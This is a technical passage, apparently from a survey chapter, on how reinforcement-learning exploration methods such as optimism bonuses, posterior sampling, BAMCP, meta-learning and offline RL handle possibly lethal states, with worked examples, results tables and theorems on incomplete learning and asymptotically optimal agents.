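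This method only partly approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour. It uses the posterior and compensates for planning with fixed beliefs, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that its guarantee is relative to the best policy for the true world, while Kolter and Ng's is relative to the best Bayesian policy.

Sorg and colleagues also tested bonuses in *Hunt the Wumpus*, a game where exploration can kill the agent. The agent has one arrow and searches a four-by-four cave for a monster. Entering the monster's square is fatal, and each other square has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells the monster and feels a breeze from pits in neighbouring squares. It earns 1 for killing the monster, nothing for dying, and loses 0.01 at every other step. Every agent had the correct prior and updated it properly, and the researchers tuned the size of each bonus.

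| Planner | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 0.266 |
| Average model plus β/√n | 0.291 |
| Average model plus β/n | 0.293 |
| Average model plus variance bonus | 0.508 |

The variance bonus did best because it drew the agent towards squares where a breeze or its absence would settle doubts about several other squares. The agent still took calculated risks. So a bonus can work in a lethal world if the agent has a good prior over hazards and can learn about dangers from adjacent squares.

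The count bonuses helped only when they were tiny. With a large β/√n, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles, rather than going into the pits. This was probably because it received a bonus for each step it stayed alive and would have received none after death, so the bonus had shifted the zero of the reward scale. Circling for a full episode of 1,000 steps reduced the agent's real reward by 10 units, ten times the reward for killing the monster.

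### Novelty bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

Large problems have too many states to count, so deep reinforcement learning uses substitutes for the visit count. One is the error of a neural network that the agent trains to predict what it will see next. In the Curiosity method, as Lidayan and colleagues describe it, the bonus is

(η/2) ‖predicted features of the next state − actual features‖²

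where η sets the scale. The error should shrink as the agent sees the same things again, but a television that flips channels at random keeps it high forever. Random network distillation avoids this particular problem by predicting features of the current state, so that the error acts as a rough visit count.

These bonuses weren't derived from Bayes-optimal planning, and developers usually add them to model-free algorithms, which learn values directly without estimating how the world works. Such an agent doesn't estimate the probability that an unvisited place is lethal. Its network starts with arbitrary values, and it learns about danger only from harm it has survived or, in a simulator, from earlier deaths. The agent receives the bonus only on arrival, so it first enters a lethal place by chance or because it has received bonuses in similar places.

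Another common bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions. Lidayan and colleagues warn that if this bonus is large enough to outweigh the penalty for damage, it could encourage a robot to overextend its joints and destroy itself.

| Method | Derived from Bayes-optimal planning? | What remains of the hazard prior |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | No | Nothing |
| Upper confidence bounds | No | Nothing |
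| MBIE-EB | No | Nothing, since it uses observed frequencies |
| Kolter and Ng | Yes, as an upper limit on the benefit of learning | Average hazard, which the bonus can swamp |
| Sorg and colleagues | In part | Average hazard, plus a bonus that vanishes with certainty |
| Prediction error | No | There was no prior to begin with |

### What the guarantees measure

Several of these algorithms come with proofs that they soon behave almost optimally, which might suggest that they can't do anything as costly as dying. The proofs allow it because of how they define a mistake. In the definition that *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes to Kakade, the agent makes a mistake at time t if the value of its policy falls more than ε below the best possible value from the state it is in at that moment:

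V^A(s_t) < V\*(s_t) − ε

An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" for MDPs, or PAC-MDP, if with high probability it makes only a polynomial number of mistakes. Once the agent is dead, its value and the best possible value are both zero, so it makes no further mistakes. Entering a lethal place therefore counts as one mistake at most. This measure can penalize hesitation far more than death, because if the new option is good, an agent that never tries it falls 20 units short at every step for as long as it lives.

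Kolter and Ng's theorem has a Bayesian target but the same feature. With probability at least 1 − δ, their agent satisfies

V^A(b_t, s_t) ≥ V\*(b_t, s_t) − ε

on all but a number of steps of order (|S||A|H⁶/ε²) log(|S||A|/δ), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Both sides refer to the current belief and the current state. If that state is lethal, each value is zero and the inequality holds. With three states, two actions, H = 100 and ε = 10, the number of permitted mistakes is of the order of 60 billion before the logarithm, and one is enough to kill the agent. Kolter and Ng explain that because their theorem makes no claim about when the mistakes occur, it avoids having to assume that the agent can get back from wherever it goes.

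They also prove that an agent can't be PAC-MDP if its bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n. In their example, one option gives a reward three-quarters of the time, and the other always gives a known reward slightly below the first option's average. After an unlucky run, the agent may permanently abandon the better option. They conclude that Bayes-optimal exploration is not PAC-MDP either. Potentially lethal options give another reason, because a Bayes-optimal agent that refuses an option with a 20% chance of being lethal will be wrong forever in the 80% of worlds where that option is good.

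Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge this problem. They define a policy's value as its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. They defend this choice with the example of an agent whose first action might lead to a state of very low value, and argue that without prior knowledge the agent can't be expected to guess which action to avoid. If the world contains a lethal state, that is the worst starting state, so an agent that dies still meets the standard. They regard their results as "primarily interesting" when every state can be reached from every other.

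*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) raises the more practical objection that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore so much that they collect little reward for a long time, and that researchers who tune the bonus to avoid this lose the guarantee. The tuned agent may well be safer, though.

### Stuck in a crater

Ergodicity is the condition that every state can be reached from every other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that researchers presented it as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a helicopter learning to fly can't recover from a crash on its own.

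They tested the point in grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. An explorer based on R-MAX, with a larger bonus for moves that would reveal more squares, dropped into low ground and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. Kolter and Ng's bonus behaved the same as the original R-MAX in these grids, because a single visit to a square reveals everything about the moves out of it.

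Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy is to keep the bonus but require that, at any time, the agent be able to get home with at least a chosen probability under its beliefs. Checking this exactly is intractable in general, so they used a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In randomly generated grids, the constrained explorer saw more of the map than the unconstrained one.

They then simulated a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps.

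| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Applying the constraint to the average model instead of the full belief did no better, even with the constraint set at 0.98. Using the average model this way is the same error as in the example of the pit whose exit may be sealed.

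The constraint is a danger term, and the experiments show that it keeps a planner that relies on bonuses from getting trapped. They don't show that a Bayes-optimal explorer would need it. If the reward is for mapping terrain, such an explorer would subtract the terrain it could no longer map from the value of entering the crater. Moldovan and Abbeel didn't include a Bayes-optimal explorer in the comparison, and computing its plan on a map of this size would be infeasible.

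### Signals that repel

Optimism is only one kind of extra reward. Lidayan and colleagues' split between the value of information and the value of opportunity gives this classification:

| | No signal about opportunity | Warns of low opportunity | Signals high opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards information | Prediction error, visit counts, action entropy, skill discovery, information gain | Empowerment, information capture | Optimism bonuses, first completion of a subtask |
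| Doesn't reward information | | Surprise minimisation, information cost, joint-angle penalties | Closeness to a goal, reaching subgoals, keeping the ball |

They place optimism bonuses in the top right because these bonuses reward both learning about an action and the high value it might have. If a place is lethal, the second part of the bonus encourages the agent to go there when it should stay away.

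The signals in the middle column are danger terms, or include one. Surprise minimisation penalises the agent for experiences it could not predict. Lidayan and colleagues explain that this helps if unpredictable situations are bad in the domain, as erratic vehicles are for a driverless car, and the algorithm doesn't already expect them to be bad. The penalty can then lead the agent to avoid such situations before its first accident. If surprises are harmless, the agent may still avoid them by staring at a wall or, in their example, by taking a taxi on a detour around Times Square because its advertisements keep changing.

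A general penalty for surprise also fails the two-bush test. A bush that may be bare and a bush that may be poisonous are equally unpredictable, so the penalty pushes the agent away from both by the same amount. A visit-count bonus makes the opposite error, drawing the agent toward both equally, because it also ignores how bad the possible outcomes are.

Empowerment comes closer to distinguishing the two. It measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next, and it can be split into a reward for having varied actions and a penalty for states where those actions no longer have predictable effects. An agent engulfed by lava can't affect anything, while one at a bare bush can still walk away. Lidayan and colleagues cite experiments in which this signal led agents to barricade themselves against lava and hide from predators.

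### Where mistakes are reversible

The best defence of optimism bonuses is that most people who use them train agents in settings where mistakes can be undone. In a simulator that restarts the agent, death is little worse than an empty option, and the missing correction is about 19.8. A bonus that is too large wastes some time there. The agent can also plan with ordinary methods instead of searching through hyper-states. The same rule becomes a problem on a robot that can't be restarted.

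Lidayan and colleagues prove that one class of extra rewards never changes which behaviour is Bayes-optimal. The designer chooses a function φ of the agent's history, such as the number of different places it has visited, and adds γφ(h′) − φ(h) to the reward at each step, where h and h′ are the histories before and after the step. Over an unlimited future, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is −φ(h₀) whatever the agent does, so they can't affect which of the two bushes it is better to choose. A system that trains agents on many worlds drawn from the prior can therefore use such rewards to speed up learning while still aiming for the same Bayes-optimal behaviour, including any caution in it.

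The added rewards must still cancel out if the agent dies. Suppose φ increases by 10 when the agent enters a new bush, and the agent receives that increase as added reward. If the bush kills it and no further reward is added, the agent keeps the 10, and the added reward has become an ordinary novelty bonus. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues include all the remaining added rewards at the final step. At death these sum to −φ, which cancels what the agent gained by entering.

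## How approximate Bayesian planners treat danger

An optimism bonus corrects an agent that plans with fixed beliefs. Other methods try to approximate the Bayes-optimal plan, because computing it exactly is impossible for all but tiny problems. In a world with three states and two actions, each step adds one of six combinations of action and next state to the history. After 20 steps there are up to 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible histories. Storing only the number of times each transition occurred merges histories that contain the same transitions in a different order, which leaves at most about 16 billion tables of counts. But an agent with γ = 0.99 has to plan hundreds of steps ahead. Guez and colleagues add that with richer priors, where an observation in one place changes beliefs about others, even applying Bayes' rule once can take a lot of computation.

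The two-bush example is easy to solve only because one visit resolves all the uncertainty. In larger problems, a planner has to leave something out of its calculation, and some omissions remove the agent's caution.

### Planning in the average world

The certainty-equivalent planner, the approximation that needs the least computation, plans in a single average world with fixed beliefs. It keeps the agent's estimate of danger but leaves out the value of information, so at p = 0.2 the agent refuses the new option whether a bad one is lethal or just empty.

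Guez and colleagues compared this kind of choice with the Gittins index in a bandit problem with γ = 0.95. One option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability. If all probabilities are equally likely at first and the first try fails, the expected payoff of the second option drops to 1/3. Its Gittins index is still above 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent tries it again, while an agent that compares only expected payoffs never does.

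### Acting on one drawn world

In posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, the agent draws one world from the posterior and takes the action that is best in that world. In the version Strens proposed in 2000, as Guez and colleagues describe it, the agent draws a new world at every step.

Suppose p = 0.5 in the lethal example. Entering is worth 60 and staying is worth 100, so the Bayes-optimal agent never enters. The posterior-sampling agent draws the good world half the time and then enters, because entering is worth 120 in that world. When it draws the lethal world, it stays out. Staying out brings no evidence about the new option, so p is still 0.5 when the agent draws again. After five independent draws, the probability that it has entered is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.969.

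A higher probability of death only delays entry. At p = 0.999, the agent still has a 63% chance of entering within 1,000 steps, and entering almost certainly kills it.

When a bad option is merely empty, this persistence is useful. At p = 0.5, the posterior-sampling agent gets an average return of 109.4, and the Bayes-optimal agent gets 109.5. When a bad option is lethal, the posterior-sampling agent averages 60.4 and the Bayes-optimal agent averages 100.

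Posterior sampling also gives the agent no reason to inspect the option before trying it. The agent plans as if a single sampled world were the real one, and in that world the option is already known to be good or lethal, so inspecting it only wastes a step. At p = 0.2, the Bayes-optimal agent would go without food for up to 14 steps to inspect the option, while the posterior-sampling agent wouldn't do so for even one step.

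Drawing more worlds can make an agent less cautious if it combines them optimistically, as the Best of Sampled Set (BOSS) method does. A BOSS agent enters if the option is good in any world it has drawn. At p = 0.9, it enters on its first decision 19% of the time with two draws and 97% of the time with 32. Guez and colleagues tested a variant of BOSS with 2 to 32 draws in problems without lethal states and found that more draws made it explore too much and earn less.

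The next table compares four planners at p = 0.2, with the known option worth 100. It assumes that each agent recognises a bad option after one visit.

| Planner | Choice if bad means empty | Average return | Choice if bad means death | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Enters | 115.8 | Stays out | 100 |
| Average model | Stays out | 100 | Stays out | 100 |
| R-MAX | Enters | 115.8 | Enters | 96.0 |
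| Posterior sampling | Enters, usually at once | 115.8 | Enters, usually at once | 96.0 |

Only the Bayes-optimal agent enters the harmless option and avoids the lethal one. The reckless planners lose 4 units here because p is only slightly above the lethal threshold of 0.167. At p = 0.9, R-MAX would get an average return of 12.

### Searching through many drawn worlds

Guez and colleagues' method, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), also draws worlds from the posterior, but it averages over many simulated futures before choosing each real action. Each simulation draws one world and keeps it until the end. The simulated agent chooses its actions from a search tree of histories, so its choices depend on what it has observed in that simulation and not on which world the planner drew. When a simulation leaves the tree, a simple default policy finishes it. The planner then adds the return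 to a running average for each action along the path.

The planner doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the simulations that reach each node are already distributed according to the posterior there. At p = 0.2, a fifth of the simulations that enter the lethal option end there, so all those that survive the first visit come from good worlds. Their average returns, including those of the simulations that ended, converge to the Bayes-optimal values, and the agent avoids the option. If the agent can inspect the option, the planner treats inspection as another branch and estimates its value in the same way.

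BAMCP also has an optimism bonus, because its simulations use an upper confidence bound to choose which branch of the tree to follow. This doesn't make the agent reckless, because the bonus leads only simulated agents into danger. The planner chooses the real action by comparing average simulated returns without the bonus.

Guez and colleagues prove that these averages converge to the Bayes-optimal values, within a chosen error, as the number of simulations grows. With too few simulations, the planner can miss a rare danger. Suppose a good new option pays 1.01 instead of 1.2, and p = 0.02. Entering is worth 0.98 × 101 = 98.98, so the agent should stay out. If 50 simulations enter, the chance that none of them draws the lethal world is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The planner then values the option at 101, and the agent enters. The chance that the agent wrongly enters falls to about 9% with 200 simulations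 and below 1% with 1,000.

These are the chances for one decision. An agent that stays out learns nothing about the option, and if it plans from scratch at every step, it draws a new sample of worlds each time. With 200 simulations per decision, it has a 61% chance of entering within ten steps. This is a milder form of the problem with posterior sampling. If a sampling error keeps the agent out of a good option, the agent can correct it at the next step, but it may not survive an error that leads it to enter a lethal one. To stay out of a lethal place for a long time, the agent needs many more simulations than one correct decision requires, or it has to reuse its earlier ones.

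Search depth also affects how cautious a planner is. BAMCP ends each simulation at the point where later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, but a planner short of time may stop sooner. With γ = 0.99, an agent that plans over its whole future refuses the earlier single meal worth 5 that has a 10% chance of being fatal. A planner that ignores everything after a fixed number of steps counts only part of the reward lost by dying, so it accepts the meal unless it looks at least 45 steps ahead. If the poison took 60 steps to work, a 45-step search would never simulate a death, however many worlds it sampled.

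A search can also miss the benefit of caution. Guez and colleagues warn that the tree search BAMCP builds on can be misled for long periods when the best policy lies in a part of the tree where rewards are mostly low. An inspection that takes several steps without food could be such a case.

In experiments, BAMCP did best on all four standard test problems. In a maze where the agent collects flags, it earned a reward of 965, compared with 671 for the BOSS variant and 185 for Kolter and Ng's bonus. None of the four problems has a lethal state, so these results show that BAMCP explores well but not that it is cautious.

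### Learning from many training worlds

Meta-learning does most of the computation before the agent faces a new task. A designer trains a neural network with memory on many tasks from some distribution, so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. In RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the network's memory stores what it has learned about the current task. VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2020, trains part of the network to turn the agent's history into an approximate posterior over tasks, which the policy uses to choose actions.

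The training distribution acts as the prior. The network's average return over training tasks is an estimate of its expected return under that prior, so a network that fully maximises this average is Bayes-optimal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit problems, all with known optimal solutions. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. The researchers also learned a mapping between the networks' memories and the states of the Bayes-optimal agents, such as counts of successes and failures. Using this mapping, each kind of agent could approximately reproduce the other's outputs, which suggests that the networks had learned to track the same information.

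None of these tasks was lethal, but the argument also applies to lethal ones. If the new option is deadly in a fifth of the training tasks, networks that avoid it get more reward on average than networks that try it, so training favours avoiding it without any danger term. If the option is never deadly in training, the network in effect learns a prior that rules out death.

Training must also treat death as permanent, which the usual set-up for RL² does not. It runs several episodes in the same task, and the network keeps its memory from one to the next. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a similar arrangement for testing how well agents adapt, with a score that adds up the returns from K episodes in one world. Suppose an episode is worth 100 with the known option, 120 with a good new one and nothing if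 the new one kills the agent. An agent that dies in the first episode starts the second knowing what killed it, and it can earn 100 in each remaining episode. Trying the new option is then better whenever

p < K/(K + 5)

The highest acceptable chance of death is 0.167 for one episode, 0.286 for two and 0.667 for ten. A network that has ten episodes in every training world will therefore learn to accept up to a two-thirds chance of death. If its designers then deploy it where it has only one episode, it will take risks well above the one-episode limit, even though its training included many deaths.

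Several groups have trained meta-learning agents on dangerous tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), the hazards are the same states in every task and give a negative reward. Agents are meant to learn to suppress exploratory moves near them. This avoidance comes from the training distribution, and the agent never has to judge whether something new is dangerous. More recent methods add a danger term. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents that adapt through memory alone and must keep their total cost within a budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield to improve the balance between reward and safety, and *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) requires every policy the agent uses in a new task to satisfy the safety constraint. Because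 these three methods include a danger term, their results can't show whether a risk-neutral network trained on fatal tasks would pass the two-bush test.

Such a network might also be cautious only about dangers like those it was trained on. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of a meta-learned agent that explores well on its training tasks but fails badly when test tasks come from a slightly wider range.

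### Caution about unfamiliar pictures and obstacles

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tried to produce caution without telling the agent what is dangerous. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations and treated each one as a sample from a posterior. In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and receives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly or 0.25 for asking for help. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing.

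An agent that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time, because any one network usually predicts that some digit is correct. This is close to posterior sampling, in which the agent treats one sample as the truth. An agent that used the least favourable of 20 networks for each picture asked for help 89% of the time. Planning for the worst no longer made the agent ask for help when the networks had seen only 1% of the training images, because the networks had not learned that asking for help reliably earns a reward.

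A risk-neutral agent would also ask for help if it thought each of the ten digits equally likely to be right, because it would expect a reward of 0.1 from guessing and 0.25 from asking.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. A simulated car received a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and a penalty of twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When the researchers put obstacles on the road, policies without risk aversion almost always drove at full speed, including those that relied on the networks' average prediction. Risk-averse policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

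Averaging over beliefs did not make the car careful, but nobody had chosen those beliefs to represent hazards. They came from how the networks happened to extrapolate, and only some networks extended the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the ditch to the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues stress that robust planning produces caution only when the agent has the right kind of uncertainty. The experiment shows that an ensemble of networks can be a poor hazard prior, but it does not test how a risk-neutral agent responds to irreversible harm, because the car lost only a few points in a crash and then drove on. The method also handles only uncertainty about rewards, whereas the danger in a lethal environment lies in where an action leads.

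### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything for itself during training. Most methods for this setting are pessimistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism is useful when it sends an agent to collect new data, but an offline learner can't collect any, so optimism only leads it to choose actions about which it knows little. Pessimistic methods therefore subtract a penalty Γ that is larger where the data are sparse:

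Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − Γ(s, a)

Here Q is the estimated value of action a in state s, r is the estimated reward, and E[V(s′)] is the estimated value of what follows. The penalty is an optimism bonus with the sign reversed, and it has a similar flaw. At p = 0.1, the average-model value of the new option is 108 whether a bad option is empty or lethal. With no data on either version, both get the same penalty, so the agent refuses both if the penalty is above 8 and accepts both if it is smaller. Strong pessimism keeps the agent out of lethal places, but it isn't caution in the sense used here.

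Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) proposed a Bayesian alternative in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. Many possible worlds may fit a dataset equally well, so the data and a prior give a posterior over worlds, and the agent faces a BAMDP when it starts to act. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best fixed policy, which always does the same thing in the same state, can do far worse than one that adapts to what it sees.

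One of their examples is a driver whose data come mostly from main roads. A pessimistic driver always takes the main road, while an adaptive one tries a side street that may be faster and turns back if it is blocked. In another, an agent in a room with four doors must work out from a picture which one is unlocked. If an agent with a fixed policy misreads the picture, it pushes at the same locked door forever.

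Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm trains a group of value networks and a policy that takes a weight for each network as input. As the agent acts, it lowers the weights of networks whose predictions turn out wrong. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent solved 79% of new ones, while a pessimistic version solved 75%. After training on 200, the agent solved 31% and the pessimistic version 23%. The gains were small on standard robot-control datasets. Ghosh and colleagues say this is because the data rarely leave several distinct possibilities open.

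In both examples, the agent can undo its mistakes. If the wrong doors opened onto a deep shaft, the agent could not try another door after falling. A Bayes-optimal policy would account for this, but only if the agent's posterior included worlds with shafts.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in a bandit problem. All the data came from an option that pays off half the time, and the agent knew nothing about a second option. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always chose the familiar option. Without the penalty, it tried the unfamiliar one briefly and then settled on the better of the two. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unfamiliar option was worse and much more when it was better. This is again the harmless case, where trying a bad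 option means missing only a few payoffs.

For larger problems they built NEUBAY, which trains 100 models of the world on the data. Like BAMCP, it picks one model for each simulated run and keeps it throughout. An agent with memory learns from these runs. Ni and colleagues compared its scores with those of leading pessimistic methods:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
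| D4RL walking and running robots | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running robots | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average was lower on every benchmark, though it set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets. It did best when the data came from poor behaviour or covered a moderate range of situations. When the data covered a narrow range, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets.

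In the "hopper" tasks, a one-legged robot hops forward, and a fall ends the episode, so the robot earns no further reward. NEUBAY scored only 54.2 on one hopper dataset with narrow coverage, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised this to 105.8. The agent knew which states end an episode, so it did not have to learn that falling is final. Ni and colleagues suggest that weak results on narrow data could come from a poor approximation of the posterior, so the agent may have misjudged which movements lead to a fall. But averaged over the 12 D4RL datasets, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest one lowered the score from 80.1 to 57.4.

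The design also limits how far ahead NEUBAY can predict danger. It cuts a simulated run short when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data, and uses a learned estimate for the rest of the run. This cut-off keeps model errors from building up over long runs, but it also stops the simulation in unfamiliar places, where a hazard prior matters most. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the agent in the real environment, which would be dangerous if failure there were fatal. They advise bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

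In their 2026 paper, Ni and colleagues continue to argue for adaptive agents but accept that some pessimism may be necessary. They also distinguish offline learning from meta-learning, in which the designer specifies the distribution of tasks and can include fatal ones. An offline learner has to construct its distribution from the data. If the dataset contains no deaths, its estimate of an unfamiliar hazard depends on how its networks extrapolate, as it did for the car that had never encountered an obstacle on the road. Ni and colleagues suggest taking the prior from a large model trained on broad data about how the world behaves, which could include dangers missing from the agent's own dataset.

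## When the prior is wrong: permanent avoidance or fatal exploration

A prior can be wrong, whether it comes from a designer, a set of training tasks or the way a network extrapolates. An agent normally corrects a wrong prior by gathering evidence, but it gets no evidence about a place it refuses to enter, and if it enters a lethal place too readily, it gets the evidence too late.

### Giving up for good

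An agent can settle permanently on the worse of two options even when nothing is dangerous and its prior is correct. Suppose the agent knows a spot that yields food on 60% of visits and can also try the feeding spot whose chance of yielding food is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the new spot has a Gittins index of about 0.703, so a Bayes-optimal agent tries it. If the first visit fails, the index drops to about 0.50 and the agent goes back to the known spot. It learns nothing more about the new spot there, so the index stays at about 0.50 and the agent never returns. If the new spot yields food on 80% of visits, one agent in five abandons it after a single visit.

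Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild analysed it in 1974 in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, in which a shop doesn't know how well its goods will sell at each of two prices. He showed that a shop that experiments optimally may still settle permanently on the less profitable price, so two identical shops with identical customers can end up charging different prices. A more patient shop experiments for longer, but at any γ below 1 it still has some chance of giving up on the better price.

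Jerker Denrell and James March described a related bias in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They studied learners that repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. When two options are equally good on average but one varies more, a learner that has good luck with the variable option returns to it, and later results bring its estimate down to the true value, while a learner that has bad luck stays away and keeps an estimate that is too low. The average estimate of the variable option across many learners is therefore too low, and the learners seem to dislike risk although nothing in their objective penalises it.

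An agent can avoid a possibly lethal option forever without ever having a bad experience with it. In the earlier choice between a known option and a new one that may yield 20% more, an agent that gives the new one a 20% chance of being lethal never tries it. If such options are in fact always safe, the agent forgoes 20 units and still believes in the 20% risk a thousand steps later. A timid mouse may similarly never gather enough evidence about a harmless object. Underestimating the danger can lead to a larger loss. An agent that puts the risk at 10% when it is actually 50% tries the new option, expecting a return of 108. Its average return is 60, which is 40 less than it would have received from the known option.

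Inspection can correct both errors, but only if the agent chooses to inspect. When it is almost sure what it would find, it doesn't look, and it enters if it expects the option to be safe or stays away if it expects it to be lethal. A prior that is wrong enough therefore also removes the agent's reason to check it.

### A fear that evidence can't remove

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior that makes AIXI, the idealised agent discussed earlier, keep to any chosen behaviour because it expects a bad outcome if it deviates. AIXI's prior favours environments that a short program can describe, so the prior depends on the programming language. For a system that only predicts, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. They show that this guarantee doesn't extend to AIXI, because its actions determine what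 it observes.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the value V be the discounted average reward per step, so V also lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior, ξ, and any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "never leave the burrow". They then add a punishing world, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The resulting prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, weights the punishing world and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small and positive.

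As long as the agent stays in the burrow, the punishing world and ξ predict every observation equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The probability of the punishing world remains 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, it is still 99% after a million steps.

Staying has the same value in the punishing world as under ξ. Leaving earns nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 otherwise, so

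V(leave) ≤ [1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 < ε

The agent therefore stays in the burrow whenever it expects more than ε there. With ε = 0.01, an agent that gets 2% of the maximum reward stays in, even if a meadow outside would give the maximum on every step. It considers leaving only when it expects less than about 1% of the maximum there, because it then has very little to lose. Looking outside also breaks the rule, so the agent won't inspect the meadow.

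This agent can even be cautious in the sense used here. Suppose it is sure that the meadow gives the maximum reward unless the world is punishing. If punishment lasts forever, leaving is worth about 0.010 and staying is worth 0.02. If punishment took away only one step's reward, after which the agent could return to the burrow, leaving would be worth about 0.030 at γ = 0.99, and the agent would go. It stays only because it believes the harm is irreversible, and the definition of caution doesn't require that belief to be true.

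Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one for AIXI with a finite lifetime. So if we know that an agent is Bayes-optimal but know nothing about its prior, we can't infer anything about how it will behave.

The dogmatic prior is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary hazard priors cause such extreme behaviour. Insisting on simple worlds doesn't reliably exclude it, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe them, and nobody has found a language that is clearly the natural choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to a lack of exploration, which preserves the prior's bias, and suggests making the Bayesian agent explore more.

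### The price of trying everything

Enough extra exploration guarantees that an agent will eventually correct every unfounded fear. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value available from its current situation. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the first agent known to meet this standard, Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more about its environment by exploring.

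Like the PAC-MDP guarantees, this standard doesn't count being stuck in a trap as a failure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by the same three researchers, proves that an agent that meets the standard will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The theorem depends on the No Heaven assumption, which rules out any course of action in the true environment whose value approaches 1, the maximum. Such a value would mean near-perfect rewards for almost all of the agent's effective horizon, forever. The environment may still give perfect rewards occasionally.

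The main step of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose an agent can repeatedly jump from a great height to test whether it can fly, but it jumps exactly five times and then stops for good. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that the sixth jump leads to perfect rewards forever. A computer could simulate this second world, so the agent's guarantee covers it. The agent would have seen the same things there, so it would also stop after five jumps and keep passing up a value of 1 for something lower, which violates the guarantee. It must therefore jump a sixth time. The same argument applies after any number of jumps and to any other behaviour that a computer could specify, so the agent must try every such behaviour infinitely often.

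If each jump has at least a probability δ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k jumps is at most

(1 − δ)^k

At δ = 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving is about 37% after 100 jumps and 0.004% after 1,000, and it tends to zero as the jumps continue. The agent can escape destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. The paper calls this incapacitation, because an agent that is active in the real world and can no longer do anything dangerous has lost most of its abilities. The paper also proves a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time, including a version of posterior sampling.

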